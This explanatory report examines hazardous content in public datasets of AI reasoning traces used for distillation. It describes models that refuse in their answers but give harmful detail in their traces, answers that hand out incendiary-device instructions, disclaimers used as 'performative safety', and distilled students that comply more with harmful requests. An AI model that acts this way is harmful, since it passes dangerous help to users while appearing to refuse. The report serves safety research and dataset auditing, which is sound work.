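# Hazardous content in public datasets of AI reasoning traces

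## Reasoning traces, distillation and the public datasets

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a reasoning model asked how long a train journey takes works through the times in writing, perhaps correcting itself, and then gives the result. Another model, usually a smaller one, acquires much of the first model's ability to solve problems when it trains on these traces. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

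Researchers, companies and hobbyists now openly share trace datasets, which are collections of questions, reasoning traces and answers for use as training data. Much of this material concerns mathematics and programming, but a dataset could also contain hazardous operational content, meaning text that gives usable practical help towards serious harm. Training on a dataset could strengthen the student model's dual-use skills, such as finding software flaws, which serve both harmless and harmful ends. It could also make the student less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if every row is harmless. How serious each concern is depends on how training on traces works and how people assemble the datasets.

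### How a student learns from a trace

Classic distillation trained the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible output, which required access to those probabilities. Distillation from traces requires only text, so anyone who has a file of a model's outputs can train on it, even if the developer has never released the model's parameters.

Distillation is usually done by supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model to imitate example responses. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which a teacher model generates prompts, traces and answers, and a smaller model trains on them.

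In one harmless example row, the question is "A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15. How long is the journey?" The trace is "From 14:50 to 16:50 is two hours. From 16:50 to 17:15 is 15 minutes. Wait, 16:50 to 17:00 is already 10 minutes, and 15 more makes 25. Check: 14:50 plus 2:25 is 17:15." The answer is "2 hours 25 minutes." In the data file, special markers show where the trace begins and ends.

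Training software cuts the row into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The student receives the question and the trace up to some point, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the student's parameters so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. The same thing happens at every position, through the trace and on through the answer. The question serves only as context: in *Compress-Distill* (2026), for instance, the student trains on the response tokens alone. If *q* is the question and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the trace followed by those of the answer, training reduces the loss

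*L* = − Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁).

If the student gives a probability of 0.5 to the token that follows "Wait, 16:50 to 17:00 is already", that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, the token adds about 0.11.

This formula does not depend on whether the text is true or harmful. The student in the example learns to write both the slip about 15 minutes and the correction, because both are in the text. The formula also gives every token equal weight, and traces are long, so most of what the student imitates is in the working. In a sample of 12,000 rows from OpenThoughts3, a large public dataset described below, the average trace was about 11,600 tokens long, while the answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number. A person who reads only the answers therefore sees a small part of the training material.

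### Why traces teach more than answers

Training on answers alone would give the student "2 hours 25 minutes" but not the steps that lead to it. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that a trace that only states a conclusion can likewise reveal the answer without the reasoning behind it. A student trained on full traces writes out intermediate steps when given a new question, and each step becomes part of the context for the next.

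A model whose reasoning can be switched on or off shows the size of this effect. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model of this kind on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. It scored 45.3% with reasoning on and 2.0% with reasoning off.

To test the effect of removing detail from traces, the same team took the 12,000 rows mentioned above and cut out the self-reflection, the passages that begin with phrases such as "wait" or "but wait". The average trace shrank from about 11,600 tokens to about 300, and the student's average score over four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 26.3. The cut also removed nearly everything else in the traces, so the drop cannot be attributed to self-reflection alone. In a separate test, the team kept the self-reflection and dropped every row whose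 trace exceeded a set length. The average score was 34.2 with a limit of 2,048 tokens and 42.3 with a limit of 8,192. Those students also had fewer rows to learn from, so this test does not separate the effect of trace length from that of the number of rows. Still, both tests suggest that much of what a student learns comes from long, complete traces.

Traces may also supply something that other training does not. According to *NaturalThoughts* (2025), reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, does not alone widen the range of reasoning a student starts with, whereas fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces can add new building blocks for it to explore. The student has probably also seen little text of this kind before. Guha and colleagues searched a large corpus of ordinary web pages for passages resembling modern reasoning traces, found that the closest matches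 they examined were not similar, and concluded that the web holds few.

However, *Beyond the Answer* notes that a detailed derivation can take a form that the student struggles to learn. A student can also outperform its teacher, at least on one narrow task. Guha and colleagues asked models to classify the ideological direction of US Supreme Court opinions. A small model scored 27% before training and about 82% after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese reasoning model that itself scored 74%. The team had kept only traces whose conclusion matched the majority of five attempts, so the student trained on a cleaner sample than the teacher typically produces.

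### Building OpenThoughts

Trace datasets became practical once developers let users see long reasoning. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, together with six smaller models distilled from it, and several groups set out to reproduce the result with open data. OpenThoughts, a project of university researchers and companies, is among the best documented. Its datasets grew from 17,000 examples to 114,000, then to one million, and then to 1.2 million in OpenThoughts3.

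Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to develop the recipe for OpenThoughts3. In each, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, trained the same small model on it, and tested the model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They varied one step of the recipe at a time and kept the option with the best average score.

The team began with the questions, drawing on 21 sources for mathematics, 27 for code and 14 for science. Some sources contained questions that people had posted on forums or set in contests. In others, a language model had invented the questions or derived them from existing text such as textbooks. No method of writing questions was clearly better, but the choice of source mattered, with a gap of 17.2 points in the student's average score between the best and worst code sources. Mixing many sources lowered scores, and the team settled on one or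 two per subject.

The team then selected which questions to keep. For code, it had a language model rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, it had a model answer each question and kept those with the longest answers. It then removed exact duplicates in mathematics and science and had the teacher answer each remaining question 16 times, so the 1.2 million examples correspond to roughly 75,000 questions.

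| Subject | Examples | Share | Where the questions came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 850,000 | 71% | Problems generated by a language model |
| Code | 250,000 | 21% | Coding puzzles from the forum network Stack Exchange; competitive programming problems |
| Science | 100,000 | 8% | Physics questions from Stack Exchange; questions extracted from organic chemistry textbooks |

Two of the team's findings were counterintuitive. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the benchmarks than QwQ-32B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but student models learned more from QwQ-32B, and the team used it as the teacher for the final dataset. The team also found that no method of removing doubtful answers clearly beat keeping every answer. It therefore kept them all, so OpenThoughts3 presumably includes traces that end in a wrong result.

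The small model trained on the full dataset averaged 55.3 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 24.0 for the model it started from. Guha and colleagues chose every step of the recipe based on benchmark performance. None of the steps screened for safety, and they reported that the finished model complied with more harmful requests than the original model did. Generating the answers alone took 22,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, which helps explain why people reuse such datasets rather than make their own.

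### Community collections and the "Claude traces"

OpenThoughts has named authors, a documented recipe and an open-weight teacher, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Many other trace datasets on the Hub, Hugging Face's website where anyone can upload models and datasets, lack most of these. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) counted 570,802 datasets of all kinds there on 1 December 2025. Hugging Face listed 1,059,710 in June 2026 and 1,130,423 in November. The counting methods may differ, and the totals do not separate traces from other data, so they show only the general pace of growth.

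The Hub's trending list is a better sign of interest in traces. Seven of the top 30 datasets in June 2026 had titles that named Claude, the model family of the US company Anthropic, or its versions Fable or Mythos. The seven ranged in size from a single recorded session to 1.1 million rows. Larger sets did not always have more downloads. The 1.1-million-row set showed 14, while a set of 38,500 rows attributed to Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 showed about 9,200. Hugging Face's November list had only one such title in its top 30, a 15,000-row set labelled Fable 5.1 with about 6,700 downloads. Trending lists favour new datasets, so this does not necessarily mean that the supply has shrunk.

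Claude is a closed model, available only through Anthropic's products and paid access, and it is often unclear what a "Claude trace" contains. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) left closed models out of its experiments because their thinking text is not publicly accessible. A dataset named after such a model may therefore contain its visible answers and actions, or a partial account of its reasoning, rather than the full trace, and it may also name the wrong model.

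A well-known teacher model does not guarantee a better student. Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, an older Claude model with a thinking mode, each write new traces and answers for an existing set of about 1,000 questions. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the student trained on Claude 3.7's output scored 87.0% and the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's scored 95.4%.

The largest collections are mergers of smaller ones. *Project Solace*, which a group called Solstice-AI published on the Hub in 2026, combines 60 datasets attributed to models such as Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Solstice-AI reports that the sources held 16,032,427 rows. It removed 3,445,534 of them (21.5%) as exact duplicates, which left 12,586,893 unique conversations in a 137.7-gigabyte file. At least 26 of the 60 sources are named after Claude or GPT models.

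The publisher removed only rows that were identical after basic normalisation, so "unique" rows can still be nearly the same. Its source list includes an agentic dataset and two cleaned versions of it, so some sessions probably appear more than once in slightly different form. The 21.5% figure still shows how often the same rows appear in different uploads.

Solstice-AI says it inspected every dataset by hand to see whether the material was real output from a 2026 model and concerned coding, reasoning or agentic work (tasks in which a model acts through software tools). It describes no check for harmful content.

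### Three routes into a dataset

How a trace reaches these datasets affects what its row is likely to contain and who has agreed to its release.

Deliberate publication is the most transparent source of public reasoning traces. A developer can release outputs of its own model, or researchers can run an open-weight model and publish what it writes. OpenThoughts3 was made the second way, with the permissively licensed QwQ-32B as its teacher. The publishers choose the questions, so they can at least decide which subjects to leave out.

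Users also share logs of their own work. In April 2026 Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) announced that people could upload sessions from coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, without preprocessing. The company named building training data as one use. Trace Commons, a non-profit on the Hub, collects sessions that users donate. These logs record whatever the user was doing rather than answers to questions designed for a dataset. The work is usually routine programming, but it could also be security work. The logs can include tool output as well as the model's own text.

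The remaining route is unauthorised collection from a paid service. The leading developers of closed models forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic has accused other companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's responses on a large scale. A company that collects data this way has little reason to publish it, but an individual who does so on a small scale may well upload it.

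The routes are hard to distinguish using the data alone. A donated session and a response obtained in breach of a provider's terms can look identical once converted to the same format, and a merged collection can mix them with properly licensed research data. Solstice-AI tags each row with a source dataset and a model name, and leaves the original licences in force. A user can learn from those tags which upload a row came from, but not how the uploader obtained it.

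## What counts as hazardous content in a reasoning trace

Anyone checking a trace dataset for hazardous operational content must first decide what counts as practical help towards serious harm. A trace that contains enough detail for a reader to carry out a poisoning would qualify, while one about a poisoning in a detective novel normally would not.

The definition applies to the trace and the answer separately, because the student model learns to imitate both. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) scored reasoning models for safety this way. A judge model gave each part a 1 if it provided substantive assistance with a harmful request and a 0 if it did not. The whole response took the higher score, so a harmful trace counted even if the answer was a refusal.

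### Toxic language, policy violations and sensitive subjects

Toxic language, such as slurs and insults, can hurt the people who read it, but it rarely helps anyone carry out a serious harm. Hazardous text can be polite, so under the scoring rubric in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the judge must disregard tone, and even a courteous response may be maximally harmful.

A policy violation is text that breaks the rules of an AI developer or a safety benchmark, and these rules cover much more than operational help. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) scored responses on twenty safety principles, including cultural sensitivity and intellectual property as well as physical harm. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) used nine risk categories, including hate speech and careless advice on finance, medicine or law. A trace that recommends an unsuitable investment could count as unsafe under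 these categories. Most of the studies below therefore use "unsafe" more broadly than "hazardous", so the share of hazardous text is probably lower than the rates they report.

Mentioning a dangerous subject is different from helping someone cause harm. A search for alarming words would flag news reports, chemistry exams and refusals. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction sentence by sentence, using one label for sentences that note a risk and another for those that supply harmful technical knowledge.

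### Criteria for an assessor

An assessor can apply the definition by considering how specific the text is, whether it is correct, how severe the harm would be, and what the text adds to easily found sources.

Specificity concerns whether a reader would know what to do next. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) measures it separately from general policy harm by having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 how specific and actionable any harmful content is. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) defined the harmfulness of an unsafe response as how much it helps with a malicious query. They found that unsafe responses from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than those from DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning, and were usually more detailed. But the scores came from models trained to rate helpfulness in general, so they may partly reflect good presentation.

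Correctness is harder to judge automatically. The rubric in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* has a single rating for how convincing or technically correct the content is, but a text can be convincing and wrong. Checking whether instructions would work often requires an expert.

Severity depends on how many people the harm could affect and whether they could recover from it. The more severe the harm, the more strictly an assessor should apply the other criteria. For example, an incomplete account of how to make a weapon that could kill thousands deserves more caution than a complete account of how to pick a lock.

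Finally, the assessor should compare the text with what anyone could find in a library or with a search engine. A fact that appears in every encyclopaedia adds little. However, a text can be more useful than its sources if it collects scattered facts, chooses correctly between conflicting accounts or explains why a common attempt fails. Traces may do this more often than answers, because they record which options the model rejected and why. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* scores texts only on refusal, specificity and convincingness, so a high score does not establish that the potential harm is severe or that the text adds anything new.

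### Four test cases

A model can refuse a request in its answer but include the withheld information in its reasoning trace. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B, an open-weight Chinese model, how to poison someone's food. The model declined in its answer and suggested emergency services and a crisis line, but it had already worked through practical aspects of the crime in its trace. If those details are specific and correct, the dataset row contains hazardous operational content despite the refusal.

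Not every such trace qualifies. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a DeepSeek-R1 model was asked to break into the networks of the United Nations. In the published excerpt, the model names some familiar types of attack before refusing. Zhou and colleagues regard this as direct help to the user, but the excerpt contains no procedure and adds little to common knowledge, so it would be a weak case under the criteria above.

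**A textbook chemistry exercise.** A typical exercise from the textbooks used for OpenThoughts3 might be to predict the product of a reaction and explain why it forms. The trace can be specific and correct, but it is not hazardous operational content because the compound is usually harmless and the explanation repeats what the textbook teaches. Many such exercises together may still strengthen a dual-use skill. The assessment would change if the trace also gave a practical route to a dangerous substance, even if the row were still labeled "exercise".

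**A defensive security walkthrough.** Suppose a trace explains how administrators can find a known flaw in their own server, confirm it is there and install the fix. An attacker could learn from it too, but if the flaw is public and the fix is available, the text gives an attacker little new, and its main effect is again on dual-use skill. A ready-made attack on a flaw that has no fix, in widely used software, would be hazardous even in a document with a defensive purpose. A warning at the top would not change this. Kakkar and colleagues call a disclaimer that accompanies harmful content "performative safety" and count it among the harmful behaviours.

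A trace might confidently describe, step by step, a weapon that could not work. It fails the correctness test, so it is not hazardous operational content, but an automated judge could easily classify it as hazardous. Under the rubric in *From Constitutions to Control*, the judge must consider whether a response materially enables the harmful goal but ignore factual accuracy. There are still reasons to remove such a row. A knowledgeable reader might correct a small error, someone could be hurt trying the steps, and the student would learn to comply with such requests.

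### Unsafe traces behind safe answers

Researchers noticed the difference between traces and answers soon after DeepSeek published R1. In February 2025 Zhou and colleagues gave harmful requests from four test sets to R1 and to a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from it. They used GPT-4o to judge the trace and the answer with the same instructions. Traces were safe less often than answers in all eight comparisons, by 2.1 to 14.3 percentage points. On a set of disguised requests known as jailbreaks, 33.2% of R1's answers and 18.9% of its traces were safe.

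These are separate totals, so they do not show how often an unsafe trace accompanies a safe answer. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly. The preprint evaluated 12 reasoning models and the version published that July covers 13, but the comparison of traces with answers used only R1 and the six models distilled from it. Before making that comparison, the team tested four automated judges against human labels on 272 responses and chose Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, which agreed with the humans 88.2% of the time.

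Two studies from 2026 repeated the measurement. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Li and colleagues tested 15 open-weight and closed models, including that one, on about 41,000 prompts each. They use "leak" to mean an unsafe trace followed by an answer that is not unsafe.

| Study | Models | Prompts | Judge | Unsafe trace, safe answer |
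|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | R1 and six distilled models | StrongREJECT (310 harmful requests) | Llama Guard | 22.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same | WildJailbreak (250 jailbreaks) | Llama Guard | 8.1% |
| Yun and colleagues | One distilled R1 model | StrongREJECT | GPT-4o | 25.2% |
| Yun and colleagues | The same | JBB-Behaviors (harmful requests) | GPT-4o | 15.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 15 reasoning models | Seven public collections | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 | 0.02% to 3.05%, depending on the model |

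The rates differ greatly even for the same model. The distilled model that Yun and colleagues tested leaked in 25.2% of its responses to StrongREJECT, but in only 0.84% of its responses in *Chain of Risk*. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues mixed StrongREJECT with six other collections, including one of real conversations with a chatbot. They also set a high threshold. Both judges scored each part of the response from 1 to 5 on every principle, and a part counted as unsafe only if the two scores averaged at least 4 on one or more principles, whereas GPT-4o only had to decide between safe and unsafe.

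In all of these results, a reviewer who read only the answers would miss some of the unsafe traces, but the share missed varies. On StrongREJECT, the figures from Jiang and colleagues imply about 39%, and those from Yun and colleagues about 33%. On WildJailbreak, the share was about 18%. In *Chain of Risk*, it was much lower for the distilled model. In a separate sample of 2,000 prompts from the same pool, 17.7% of that model's traces were unsafe, so only about one unsafe trace in twenty had a safe answer.

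Reading only the traces can also miss hazardous content, because a safe-looking trace may be followed by an unsafe answer. Li and colleagues call this an "escape", the opposite of leaking. Escapes were rarer than leaks for nine of their 15 models and more common for the other six. On average, traces were more severe than answers for all 15 models, but by at most 0.028 points on the five-point scale, because most responses were harmless.

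Li and colleagues caution that a visible trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to understand the model, but it matters less here because a student model trains on the visible text.

In August 2026 Wu and colleagues published TRACE, a benchmark designed mainly to test guard models, classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. It has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, of which 57% are unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and a version of each edited to suppress refusals responded to the prompts. Three larger models then labelled every prompt, trace and answer by majority vote. Humans reviewed the cases in which no model in the majority identified supporting text.

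46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were labeled unsafe, though a trace and its answer sometimes received different labels. Half of the models tested had their refusals suppressed, so these percentages don't describe ordinary models. The team kept 5,000 of a possible 7,972 responses, four per prompt, after removing those with no trace or no answer.

### What the sentences in a harmful trace do

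A single label for a whole trace does not show how much of it is operational. Kakkar and colleagues therefore labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by what each sentence contributes. The traces came from four open-weight models, including QwQ-32B, the teacher for OpenThoughts3, and OpenThinker-7B, a student from the same project. They selected only traces already labelled harmful or partly harmful in an earlier dataset.

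Ten of the 16 labels are for harmful behaviour. Some cover sentences that lead up to compliance, such as overriding an impulse to refuse, assuming that the user has a good motive, or adopting a character who would help. Others cover carrying out the task: dividing it into steps, supplying and checking technical knowledge, and working around obstacles. Another covers advice on avoiding detection. Three labels are for sentences that support safety, such as a warning or a safer alternative, and three are for neutral ones, such as filler.

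Distinguishing sentences that supply knowledge from those that only divide a task into steps is especially useful for identifying hazardous operational content. Kakkar and colleagues suggest imagining the trace without a given sentence. The sentence supplies knowledge if the reader would then lack information, rather than just part of the outline. For example, "Next, consider the materials" is only part of the outline, whereas a sentence that gives the materials and quantities supplies knowledge.

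Sentences that supplied harmful knowledge were the most common type, at 39.2% of the total. Including workarounds and advice on avoiding detection raises the figure to 46.9%. About half of the sentences therefore had some other function, even though the traces were chosen because they were harmful. A sentence could receive these labels even if its information was wrong or easy to find, so not all of the 46.9% would meet the criteria above.

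The label a sentence needs can depend on what follows it. "This activity is illegal" counts as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, but as performative safety if harmful instructions follow. In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful execution, the five sentences before that point contained neither a safety warning nor an attempt to justify compliance, so a search for phrases that sound like rationalisation would miss many harmful passages.

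### How well automated judges read traces

The rates above depend on automated judges, which are less reliable on traces than on answers. Yun and colleagues had five people label 100 responses from a distilled R1 model and compared the labels with those of six automated evaluators. All six were less accurate on traces, by 5 to 24 percentage points. The best, GPT-4o, was 90% accurate on answers and 85% on traces. Its 15% error rate on traces is large relative to the 25.2% of responses found to have an unsafe trace and a safe answer, so the 25.2% figure suggests that the problem is common but is not a precise measurement.

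Wu and colleagues found the same difficulty in a larger test of 18 guard models. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the model flags. The average score was 75.75% for prompts, 70.53% for answers and 66.31% for traces. The best guard model for traces, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84.26%. It missed 13.65% of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.77% of the safe ones, which are high error rates for a filter. When the prompt hid its request in a simple code, the model's score on traces fell to 38.85%.

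Guard models were also poor at showing which words made a trace unsafe. Only three of the model families explain their decisions, and the best explanations scored 14.88% for overlap with the evidence annotators had marked. An assessor would still have to read a flagged trace to tell whether it is hazardous or merely offensive.

Labelling individual sentences was harder still. Kakkar and colleagues scored detectors by averaging F1 over all 16 labels, so that rare labels counted as much as common ones. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.56 out of 1, and a small Llama model that the team trained for the task scored 0.64. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations scored above 0.85 at separating harmful sentences from the rest, but about 0.46 to 0.50 on the full set of labels. A detector can therefore be good at recognising harmful sentences and still fail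 to separate a harmful plan from usable instructions.

Detectors can probably achieve better scores than these. The general-purpose models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the detectors judged each sentence in isolation, although the right label often depends on context. The labels are also imperfect. People labelled 691 sentences with good agreement, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full collection, so the scores largely measure agreement with its labels.

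### Harmful prompts and ordinary datasets

Most of these studies deliberately gave models harmful requests. The prompts the researchers used from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak were all harmful, and *HarmThoughts* excludes every trace that its source had marked as safe. Most prompts in TRACE are also unsafe, although it includes ordinary conversations. OpenThoughts3, by contrast, is mostly mathematics and code, so the rates in these studies are not estimates of how much of a dataset like it is unsafe.

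The number of unsafe traces in a dataset depends heavily on how many of its prompts are harmful. Suppose that one in 10,000 prompts in a million-row dataset is a harmful request, and that the teacher responds to a quarter of these with an unsafe trace and a safe answer, about the rate that Yun and colleagues found on StrongREJECT. The dataset would then contain 25 such rows, or 0.0025% of the total. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and for most community collections nobody has published the real proportion.

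The calculation also leaves out harmful responses to innocent questions. In one escape that Li and colleagues give as an example, a user asked for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2. The trace discussed the game's setting, but the answer gave instructions for real incendiary and explosive devices, which the researchers removed from the published version. A publisher who checked only the questions would probably have kept that row. Finding out how common such rows are requires an audit of the datasets' traces and answers.

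## Whether hazardous knowledge and skill pass to the student

Finding hazardous rows in a trace dataset would not settle whether the models trained on it become more dangerous. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Public trace datasets contain hazardous operational content or examples of a dual-use skill.
2. Student models learn that content or skill from the traces.
3. What they learn adds to what they already knew from earlier training.
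4. People can use the student without the safeguards that surrounded the teacher.

If all four are true, someone who downloads the student can get dangerous help that neither the teacher nor the original version of the student would have given. The argument fails if any one is false. The evidence is much better for dual-use skill than for hazardous text. OpenAI has directly compared what students learn about cybersecurity from different kinds of teacher output, while the closest evidence on hazardous text comes from models trained on scientific writing rather than on traces.

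### What the datasets contain

Public trace datasets contain material that exercises dual-use skills, such as the code and chemistry questions in OpenThoughts3 and any security work in donated coding sessions.

The amount of hazardous text is mostly unknown, because the studies described earlier deliberately used harmful requests. OpenAI warned in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) that a model's reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer. That is a good reason to check traces, but it doesn't show how many contain such information.

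### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning and withholds the exact trace. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, dated 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on whether this limits what a student can learn.

The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship when it was released in September. It worked through programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained one version of a student model on the summaries that a user would see and another on the exact traces. Both versions then received a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Finally, OpenAI ran them on two cybersecurity tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as that used in web browsers.

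The scores below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the experiment. The reasoning limit is the most the student could write while working, measured in weighted tokens. The largest limit was about 520,000 weighted tokens.

| Test | Stage | Reasoning limit | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
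| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

At the largest limit, the student trained on exact traces did better on both tests than the student trained on summaries, before and after reinforcement learning. The relative difference was greatest on SEC-bench Pro before reinforcement learning, when the student trained on summaries scored close to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised that student's score to 30.6%, more than twice what the student trained on exact traces had scored beforehand. Much of the final score therefore came from reinforcement learning, although the exact traces still gave an advantage of 7.8 points.

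At the smaller limit, the order on ExploitBench reversed. This may be because a student trained on long traces also writes long traces, and reaches the limit before it gives an answer. Someone who keeps the student's reasoning short to save compute might see no benefit from the exact traces.

OpenAI concluded that large numbers of exact traces can teach skills beyond the original tasks, even if the traces record only authorised work, and that protecting the traces limits this transfer. The scores support both conclusions, but they come from one class of teacher and one student model, and OpenAI has said it will test other students and training methods. The company also has a commercial interest in keeping its traces private. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that data easily available from closed models could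 improve a student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did.

Few public datasets match either version of OpenAI's training data. Datasets named after closed models often contain text closer to the summaries, while those made with open-weight teachers contain exact traces, but usually from a less capable model than Astra. The size of the effect in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to the effect of training on a particular public dataset.

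### Why a gain in skill says little about hazardous text

OpenAI's student models learned from programming and defensive work, and the tests measured, among other things, how well they could attack software. The students could gain this skill without any hazardous operational content in the training rows, so a publisher could remove every hazardous row from a dataset and still pass on the skill.

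OpenAI's scores also do not show whether a student would retain a hazardous procedure from its training data or reproduce it correctly. Finding software flaws is a general skill that thousands of rows can exercise in different settings, and the student can then be trained further on problems that a computer can mark. A hazardous procedure might appear in only one row of a large dataset.

Results from software may not carry over to biology or chemistry. A model can run a program to see whether it works, but it usually cannot test a laboratory procedure, and a person would still have to carry out the physical steps. Even within cybersecurity, exploiting known flaws in a benchmark is easier than breaking into a system that someone is actively defending.

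### Removing hazardous knowledge from early training

A language model first learns from a vast amount of general text, a stage called pretraining, before anyone fine-tunes it on traces. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if developers remove dual-use biology text from the pretraining data, and whether later training can restore the missing knowledge.

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. To avoid testing dangerous knowledge directly, the team asked the models about related but harmless biology, such as laboratory techniques that have both medical and hostile uses.

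Many of these questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline.

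The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. But it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful material. Harmless training data can therefore bring back knowledge that a developer has only suppressed, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model never had.

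Giving the filtered models information in the prompt was far more effective than fine-tuning them. They answered well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

These results suggest that a few stray rows would not teach a student a whole field. At the average length of the OpenThoughts3 traces described earlier, 300 million tokens is about 26,000 traces, all on one subject. The 25 rows in the previous section's invented example would contain about 290,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth as many.

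However, a student may learn more per token from a reasoning trace than from a scientific paper, because the trace works through a problem step by step. A usable procedure can also be short, and a general biology test would not show whether a student had memorised one. O'Brien and colleagues used fairly small models that had not been trained as chatbots, and a larger student might learn more from each example.

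### What the student already knew

Pretraining probably exposed most students to some hazardous or dual-use text. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering such text out, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. If a student already has the facts in a hazardous trace, training on that trace adds less.

O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a "wrapper", a small change that makes the capabilities look different. Further fine-tuning on a relevant task can then quickly revive an ability that seemed lost. If this is also true of hazardous subjects, training on hazardous traces would mostly make existing knowledge easier to bring out.

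The Nemotron model described earlier did far better at mathematics with its reasoning switched on, although its parameters, and so the facts stored in them, did not change. A student that learns to reason at length may likewise combine scattered facts that it already held. It could then become more useful for a harmful project even if no row in its training data related to that project.

Some traces may contain information that is new to the student. A large teacher can retain rare facts that a small student never learned, and logs from coding agents can include the output of software tools, which may be new to both models. Such facts are more likely to matter in a specialised field than in one that textbooks cover well.

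Researchers could measure what the hazardous rows add by training two copies of a student on the same dataset, one with those rows and one without, then testing both copies and the original model for hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's experiment varied the form of the reasoning and *Deep Ignorance* varied the pretraining data, so neither provides this comparison. Of the four premises, the one that traces add hazardous knowledge has the least direct evidence.

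Anyone can search a public dataset without training a model on it, so the student adds danger only if it makes the hazardous information easier to find, understand or apply. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a model that finds harmful information with a search tool probably offers limited extra help, because a person could use the tool directly.

### Copied models and the teacher's safeguards

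The claim that students escape their teacher's safeguards is prominent in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's outputs to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
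|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; control of computers; vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use |

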